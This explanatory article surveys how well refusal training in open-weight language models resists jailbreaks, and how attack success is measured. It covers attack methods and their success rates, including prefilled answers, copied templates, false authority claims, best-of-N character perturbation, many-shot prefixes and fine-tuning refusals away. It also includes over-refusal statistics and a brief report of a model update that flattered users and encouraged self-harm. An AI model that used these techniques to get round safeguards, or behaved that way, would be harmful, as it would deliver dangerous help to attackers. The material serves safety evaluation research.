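# How Well Refusal Training in Open-Weight Models Withstands Casual and Determined Attacks

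## What is refusal training, and what changes when a model's weights are public?

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Some of these models can run on a single graphics processor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025 with 117 billion weights, fits on one with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

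A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. The same open-weight model can look very safe or hardly safe at all, depending on which jailbreaks a tester tries. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. The researchers, from FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that stress-tests AI systems, first made harmful requests directly, and the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. What refusal training does to a model explains how both figures can be true.

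### How a text predictor becomes an assistant that refuses

Developers start with pretraining. The model processes trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Given a request $x$ and the part of the answer already written, $y_{<t}$, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

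To produce an answer, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained has absorbed a lot of information but doesn't reliably act as an assistant. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are common in the training text. Post-training trains the model to act as an assistant, and refusal training is part of that process.

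The simplest method is supervised training on examples. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful answers, then adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

The first sum runs over harmful requests $x_h$ and their refusals $y_r$, and the second over benign requests $x_b$ and their proper answers $y_a$. The loss $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, which shrinks as the model gives the target reply more probability. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums. At $\alpha = 1$ a model could minimize the loss by refusing everything, so the second sum is needed to keep it useful.

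Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward $r(x,y)$, and training shifts probability towards answers that score well. The usual objective, to be made as large as possible, is

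$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far apart their answers have drifted, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Developers often base the reward on preferences, using a second model trained on comparisons by people or by an AI system. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) lists both versions among the common ways to train refusals, along with deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for gpt-oss.

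The choice of method matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, took three small pretrained models and trained each to refuse in three ways: on examples, on examples with written reasoning, and on preference pairs. They then tried two sets of harmful prompts. StrongREJECT mixes direct requests with well-known disguises, and WildJailbreak holds 2,000 adversarial prompts. A third set, XSTest, supplied harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

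| Refusal training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Examples | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Preference pairs | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |

Training on preference pairs worked best on both sets of harmful prompts. One model trained this way gave almost no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, but it still gave them to a fifth of the WildJailbreak prompts and refused a third of the harmless ones. Gemma-2-9B did better after the same training, giving harmful answers to 0.0% of StrongREJECT prompts and 3.4% of WildJailbreak prompts, though its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 31.6%. The preference runs used a different selection of training prompts from the other two methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of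 the method. All three models are also small by current standards.

### What refusal training leaves in place

Refusal training changes how likely a model is to refuse a request. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe the usual effect as a high probability on refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt. The training does not necessarily change what the model could write if its answer began differently.

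*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. OpenAI demonstrated fairly directly, with its own model gpt-oss, that most of this knowledge remains. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers gave the model a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores held up on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

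GPQA tests general science, so this result shows that the model kept its ability when its refusals were removed, but is only indirect evidence that the model had dangerous knowledge all along. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Security Stress Test*. They found that another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken, and gave detailed answers to severe requests. They had not altered the weights, so the knowledge behind those answers must have been in the model as released.

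A developer who wants the knowledge gone has to filter it out of the pretraining data. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, with particular attention to hazardous biology. Moonshot removed hacking material before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Casper and colleagues think filtering can work for whole fields of science but see little sign that it instils a tendency such as refusing. They also note one study that found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

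### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or an API (an interface for other programs). Refusal training is one of several safeguards for such a model. Knight and colleagues describe input filters that screen requests, output filters that screen answers, and monitoring of user activity for patterns of misuse. Some developers also run monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. A developer can also check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its rules.

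A refusal from a hosted service may have little to do with the model's weights, because so many other layers can produce one. *RefusalBench* gave 19 leading models the same biological research prompts in May 2026 and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Models reached through Anthropic's API had far higher odds of refusing, and 99.8% of their strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. The researchers attribute the effect to how the models were accessed rather than to their weights.

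Downloading a model removes the outer layers of protection. The user runs the software and can leave out any filter, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. The developer has no account to close and no central log to inspect. Later repairs do not reach existing copies. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledged at release that determined attackers could train the refusals away and that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. Businesses that build on the model may have to recreate the protections that come with OpenAI's hosted products.

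A developer can publish a new version, but the old one stays in circulation, and the new one may not resist jailbreaks any better. The DeepSeek test included a jailbreak that someone had written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Hosting lets a developer add outer safeguards to a model but is not a safeguard in itself, and some developers have used that opportunity much better than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI compared four hosted models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they put the likely cost above $14,000. Open weights also have benefits, since independent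 researchers can study the model in ways that a hosted service rarely permits.

This difference makes proprietary and open-weight models hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without safety filters, because that is how a motivated attacker would use them. The index is a reasonable measure of what an attacker faces but a poor guide to which models have better refusal training, since filters may be helping the proprietary ones.

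### What an attacker can see and change

Security researchers sort attackers by their access to the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, define three levels:

- With black-box access the attacker can send any input but sees only the finished output.
- With output-probability access the attacker also sees the scores the model gives to possible tokens, and so can tell whether a failed attempt came close.
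- With white-box access the attacker has the weights, can observe the model's internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. They can also edit the weights or train them further, which goes beyond the definition of white-box access. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers from Waterloo and FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

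Hosted services also differ in how much of the conversation a user controls. Some accept only the user's message. Others let the user write the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and a few let the user supply the opening words of the answer. DeepSeek's own service allowed both, so the FAR.AI testers could write the start of an answer without downloading anything.

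### Why attackers do not form a single ladder

Attacks differ in the attacker's access and skill, the computing power required, the number of tries per request (the query budget), and whether the attack adapts to its target. A static attack reuses a fixed set of prompts against every model, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the particular model or defence. The evidence does not support combining these five factors into one scale from amateur to expert.

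In three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more time and access did not raise the success rate. The copied jailbreak took about 15 minutes of the attacker's time, required control of only the user message, and succeeded on every request. A false claim of special authority took 45 minutes and also required control of the system message. Fixing the start of the answer took 150 minutes and required control of that text as well as both messages. These last two attacks each succeeded on 99.6% of requests.

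An attack that needs more computing is also not necessarily more effective. GCG, a well-known automated gradient-based attack, needs white-box access and 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a 20-token suffix. Yet Nasr and colleagues report that human experts working by trial and error routinely outperform such automated attacks, and they regard current gradient-based methods as unreliable.

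Adapting the attack to the defence seems to matter more. The same researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads. Most of the defences had near-zero reported attack success rates, but attacks fitted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team deliberately assumed ample computing power, so the result shows that the defences can fail but provides less evidence about how much computing power an attacker needs.

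Skill is the hardest of the five to assess because people can easily share it. In FAR.AI's comparison of hosted models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. But once an expert posts a jailbreak, the next user only needs to copy it. Some of the working attacks in that comparison used parts from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes of searching.

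Any order of attacks is therefore partly a matter of convenience. The usual starting point is a casual attempt, either a direct request or a jailbreak that the attacker has improvised or copied. Many copied jailbreaks are template attacks, which use a fixed wording or transformation that can be applied to any harmful request. Skilled people can do more over a whole conversation by adapting to the model's responses. Automated attacks use a program to propose, test and improve prompts. An attacker who has the weights can leave the prompt unchanged and write the start of the model's answer (a prefill attack), or alter the model until it no longer refuses.

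## How is an attack judged to have succeeded?

A jailbreak test begins with a list of harmful requests. The tester applies an attack to each one, for example by wrapping it in a story, and sends the result to the model. A judge then compares the model's answer with the original request and decides whether the answer counts as harmful help. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model, since a large test produces thousands of answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests whose answers are judged to be harmful help.

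Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write these steps as functions. With one answer per request, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i)),\, P_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $\tau$ is the attack, $L$ is the model and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for harmful help and 0 otherwise. For a direct request, $\tau$ leaves $P_i$ unchanged. If the tester allows several tries per request, the request often counts as a success when any one of them succeeds.

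### The requests

Researchers rarely write their own list of harmful requests. Many use AdvBench, from 2023, or one of two sets from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which were designed to make tests easier to repeat. HarmBench contains 400 requests on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, and came with 16 attack methods and its own judge. JailbreakBench focuses more on fixed test settings and runnable attacks, so that researchers can track attacks and defences over time.

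The name of a request set doesn't identify the attack used. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes leaderboard results obtained by sending the 400 requests to models directly, with none of the 16 attacks, and using a different judge from the original. A good score shows only that a model refuses when asked plainly. The lab also lists this version as saturated, meaning roughly that it no longer separates good models from better ones.

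Some supposedly harmful requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks and found questions about how to use adult dating apps and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was supposed to break. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without a jailbreak, but these rates overstate how often the models gave harmful answers, because some of the requests were harmless. ClearHarm, which FAR.AI published in 2025, avoids this problem by including only requests with no plausible innocent purpose, so refusing is always right.

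StrongREJECT, also from 2024, addresses a different weakness, the "empty" jailbreak that gets a useless answer. Its judge can score answers between 0 and 1 instead of giving a yes or no.

FORTRESS, a set built by Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, differs from all of these because the attack is already in the prompt. Human experts probed leading models in the spring of 2025 and then wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt is paired with a harmless one on a similar subject and comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the model's answer, such as whether it gives specific quantities. A model's risk score is the average share of those questions answered yes. FORTRESS uses fixed, single-message attacks, so it doesn't measure what a persistent person could achieve by replying.

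### What the judge counts

The simplest judge searches each answer for a refusal phrase such as "sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Knight and colleagues note that this fails when a model refuses in its first paragraph and complies in its second. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls such answers "hedged compliance."

The opposite mistake, counting a safe answer as a successful attack, is probably becoming more common. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, where older training would have produced a flat refusal. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would mark many of these answers as jailbreaks.

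An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the rule for judging answers. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a model and gets an answer to each. A lenient judge counts every answer that doesn't open with a refusal as a success, while a strict judge counts only answers that contain correct and usable help, wherever in the answer it appears.

| Kind of answer (invented figures) | Answers | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
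|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and nothing else | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal followed by correct, usable help | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Safe general information | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Willing but vague | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Detailed but wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Detailed and correct | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **ASR** | **100** | **55%** | **17%** |

The same answers give an attack success rate (ASR) of 55% under the lenient judge and 17% under the strict one. The strict judge also counts five answers as successes that the lenient judge counts as failures, so it isn't just a tougher version of the lenient one. Applying the strict rule takes expert knowledge. A judge that otherwise applied the rule correctly but couldn't tell a correct chemical procedure from a wrong one would give an ASR of 27%.

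A test of whether refusal training held should count willing answers even when they are useless, because a more capable model with the same willingness would give useful ones. The strict rule is better for measuring what an attacker gains.

Success is harder to judge for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, because the harm may lie in an action instead of the text. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), describes a December 2026 test in which the evaluation company Arena gave 15 open-weight models dangerous tasks inside an isolated computer environment. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action, which a judge that read only the final message would have missed.

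### How often judges are wrong

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can miss harmful answers, and it can flag harmless ones. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then the rate a tester should expect to see is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

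Chouldechova and colleagues show how one judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, both systems give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. For one system, it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. As evidence that this can happen in practice, they cite a study in which both judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

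*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest recent check of judges against people. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used StrongREJECT's judge to pick out answers that looked harmful and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 harmful, or about 22% (the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges did only slightly better than that, though HarmBench's judge was correct on only about 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to direct requests.

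The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals. Plain refusals are easy to judge and make up the bulk of many tests, so these judges do somewhat better than a coin flip in ordinary use. However, the answers that decide an attack success rate were still in the sample.

Adding a second judge model is of limited help, because the judges in the study were almost unanimously wrong on several kinds of request. Changing the threshold at which a judge labels an answer harmful didn't fix the problem either.

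False alarms inflate the measured success rate most when an attack makes many tries. Best-of-N, an automated attack in the same study, randomly changes the spelling of a request and can try up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers would produce about ten false successes, and a tester who stops at the first one would record a jailbreak. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people also rate harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before counting that request as a success.

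Knight and colleagues had much better results with their judges. Three leading models of the time answered the yes-or-no questions for each FORTRESS prompt, and their majority vote matched human judgement 89% of the time. These judges were stronger models, had more specific questions and were given easy answers to grade, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the questions. Writing a separate set of questions for every prompt takes expert time, but that seems a sensible use of it.

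### Whether the answers are any good

Even the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* recorded whether the model attempted to comply, so an answer with false instructions still counted as harmful. Checking whether jailbroken answers are correct requires someone who knows the right answer, and few people are qualified to check instructions for a weapon or should be testing them.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse questions that are harmless and easy to mark. They took school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions and made Llama 3.1 models refuse them, either through a standing instruction or through further training. The instruction was enough to make the 70-billion-weight model refuse 99.6% of the mathematics problems. The researchers then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. They define the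 jailbreak tax as

$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions the model answers correctly before refusal training. JailUtil is the share it answers correctly under the jailbreak, excluding questions it still refuses. A tax of 0 means the model is as accurate on the questions it answers under the jailbreak as it was before refusal training.

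The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks with similar success rates. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, reduced the model's accuracy very little. Attacks in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt reduced it far more, by up to 92% in mathematics, even though the researchers had told the second model not to change the question itself.

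Jailbreaks seem to impair more capable models much less than weaker ones, so a jailbroken model may still be competent enough to be dangerous. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's hosted Claude models with five sets of biology and general science questions. The weakest model lost about a third of its accuracy on average, while the strongest, when allowed to reason at length, lost less than a tenth. Most of these jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of plain recall.

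Those models are hosted, but the explanation doesn't depend on hosting, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, which barely fell when it was jailbroken, are consistent with it. A high ASR may therefore overstate what an attacker gets from an old, small open-weight model, but probably not by much for a recent, large one. There is less evidence for long tasks. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues on an agentic task, the average loss was 40%.

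### Why rates from different papers don't compare

An attack success rate (ASR) can change with the researcher's choice of request set, model, judge and procedure. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to hold most of these fixed. They built a system in which AI agents turn jailbreak papers into working code, and used it to reproduce 30 attacks.

The original papers used different benchmarks and judges. Twenty-three of the attacks had results on AdvBench and seven on JailbreakBench. The judges included GPT-4, two Llama models and, for three attacks, people. Fang and colleagues cite two attacks with published success rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. The first rate was measured on AdvBench with GPT-4 as judge and the second on JailbreakBench with GPT-4o, so the difference doesn't show which attack is better. The number of tries can differ even more. Chouldechova and colleagues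 found a paper that compared the best of 392 answers per request for one attack with a single answer for another.

Fang and colleagues first repeated each attack under its own paper's conditions. Their rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this was because errors in both directions largely cancelled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and the largest were 16 points below and 20 above. Small details of the code explain some of these gaps. For five attacks, the agents reached an average ASR of 66.5% when they worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they could also consult the original code. If one attack leads another by five points and the two figures come from different papers, the difference could easily be noise.

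They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one request set, AdvBench, and one judge, GPT-4o. The average ASR was 71.4% for one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and 9.1% for another, gpt-oss-120b. One attack that always worked on Qwen never worked on gpt-oss. Half of the attacks failed completely against gpt-oss, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. A determined attacker can choose those two, which makes the 9.1% average close to irrelevant for that kind of attacker.

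This comparison is much fairer than any that could be assembled from the original papers, but it is still uneven. Each attack kept its own paper's settings, so some built a single prompt per request while others had up to 20 tries. Using the same judge throughout removes differences between judges, but that judge may still score some models or attacks less accurately than others. None of the 30 attacks requires the model's weights, so even the worst figure for gpt-oss covers only attacks through the prompt.

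Testers can at least state their test conditions when they report a result. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. The company also keeps its test prompts private so that they don't end up in training data and make later models look safer than they are.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

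A model could reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. XSTest is a common test set for this. Its 450 prompts include both harmless requests and unsafe ones that resemble them, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page.

FORTRESS has its harmless twins for the same purpose. Knight and colleagues report both scores for five open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025:

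| Model | Risk score on harmful prompts (0–100) | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 1.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0% |

The safest of the five models on harmful prompts also refused the most harmless ones, and the riskiest refused the fewest. The trade-off isn't strict, since Mixtral refused twice as many harmless prompts as the smaller Llama model and still had a higher risk score. Over-refusal rates also don't carry over from one prompt set to another. The small research models that refused a third of XSTest's harmless prompts after preference training might have done much better on these twins, which are about things like history and aren't written as deliberately to sound dangerous.

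The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. It draws on five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and of OR-Bench, another over-refusal test. Refusals get more weight because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer. Open-weight models run without outside filters, so their scores reflect the weights alone.

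A combined score is reasonable for a business choosing a model, because the business suffers both when the model answers harmful requests and when it refuses harmless ones. The refusal rate on harmful requests is more informative about attackers, who lose nothing when a model refuses harmless questions. Even that rate covers only fairly ordinary attacks. One of the five evaluations tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, and the company has left more sophisticated techniques for future versions.

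## How do the number of tries and the attacker's cost change the result?

A language model usually draws its answers at random, so a request that it refuses once may get harmful help on the next try. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent. All $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 299. Someone who has downloaded the model can leave a program running overnight to make that many tries.

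### Why the average success rate isn't enough

The figure of 63% assumes that every request has the same $p$. If instead half the requests have $p = 2\%$ and the other half have $p = 0$, a single try still succeeds on 1% of requests on average, but 100 tries succeed on only 43% (87% of the first half and none of the second). No number of tries will take the rate above 50%. For a given average $p$, repetition helps an attacker less when $p$ varies more between requests.

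Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in two Llama 2 chat models. They sent 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings and drew 49 answers per request under each. The settings differed partly in temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to a small chance that adds up over 49 tries.

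The number of tries can decide which attack looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison that allowed one attack 392 answers per request and GCG only one. The first attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better.

Repeating a request unchanged is also a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same requests with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges differed slightly, and all of these figures are inflated because some of the 160 requests are harmless. Still, anyone who reports a new jailbreak's best result from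 50 tries should show that it beats sending the unaltered request 50 times.

The formula overestimates the benefit of repeating a prompt at a temperature of zero, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because $p$ rises from one try to the next.

### Any attack, the best attack and pass@k

Testers who run several attacks on the same requests can combine the results in different ways. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ obtains a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then, for $n$ requests,

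$$\text{best-attack rate} = \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ia} \qquad\quad \text{any-attack rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a s_{ia}$$

Suppose a tester has ten requests and three attacks. Attack A succeeds on four requests. Attack B succeeds on five, including two that A also breaks. Attack C succeeds on only two, both of which A also breaks. The average rate is 37%, the best-attack rate is 50% and the any-attack rate is 70%.

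The best-attack rate measures how often an attacker succeeds by copying one jailbreak and using it for every request. The any-attack rate measures success for someone who will try every attack on the list to get an answer to a particular request. Developers who publish a model's weights should probably care more about the any-attack rate, since nothing stops an attacker from trying the whole list. But adding attacks to the list can raise this rate and never lower it, so two any-attack rates are comparable only if they come from the same list.

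Pass@k comes from tests of code-writing models. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers succeeds, averaged over the tasks. A tester draws $n$ answers to a task, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the $c$ successes, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include no success. With one success among 100 answers, pass@10 is 10%. For a jailbreak, pass@k measures the risk from an attacker who has $k$ tries and can recognise a good answer. A programmer can test code by running it, but someone with 10,000 sets of instructions for a weapon, one of them correct, has no comparably easy test. Pass@k may therefore overstate what an unskilled attacker gains when $k$ is large.

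### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In the best-known demonstration of repeated tries, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tried each of 159 direct requests from HarmBench up to 10,000 times, randomly shuffling letters, switching capitals and altering characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading hosted model at the time, gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when asked once, without alterations. The rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 versions, at a cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000.

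Open-weight models did no better. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 52% against a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal states when it begins a harmful answer.

People read every answer the judge flagged, so these figures are more trustworthy than most. The readers counted partial help as a success, which may make some rates too high, but the judge's false alarms sometimes ended the search early, so a few rates may be too low.

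Over 500 tries, randomly altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain repetition on the three hosted models that the researchers compared. But the attack works mostly by luck. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They also found no pattern linking the changes that worked to the content of the requests. An attacker therefore has to start a new search for each request, whereas a good template works on many requests.

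Combining the two approaches is much more efficient than using either alone. Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot jailbreak in front of each request. This prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but combining it with random changes cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

### Predicting success at larger numbers of tries

Few testers can afford 10,000 tries per request, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted their results well:

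$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tries, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. From the first 1,000 tries, the curve predicted the text success rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Its predictions tended to be too low for the models that ended with high rates.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar curve from the spread of $p$ over the requests. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still fail after $N$ tries then shrinks roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is small when many requests have a chance close to zero, and the failing share then falls slowly. A tester who has measured $n$ tries can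 extrapolate with

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx 1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 100 tries break 60% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.3, for example, 1,000 tries should break about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points. Putting each request's measured success rate into $1-(1-p)^N$ instead gave an average error of 12.04 points, because this formula treats a request with no success in 100 tries as impossible to break. For random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, this formula predicted a success rate of 81% at 1,000 tries, but the true rate was 98%.

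Their results also show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack by a model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random text changes on the first try. By the fifteenth try the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they led by 93% to 75%. Testing with only one try per request would have missed that the random changes were the greater threat over many tries.

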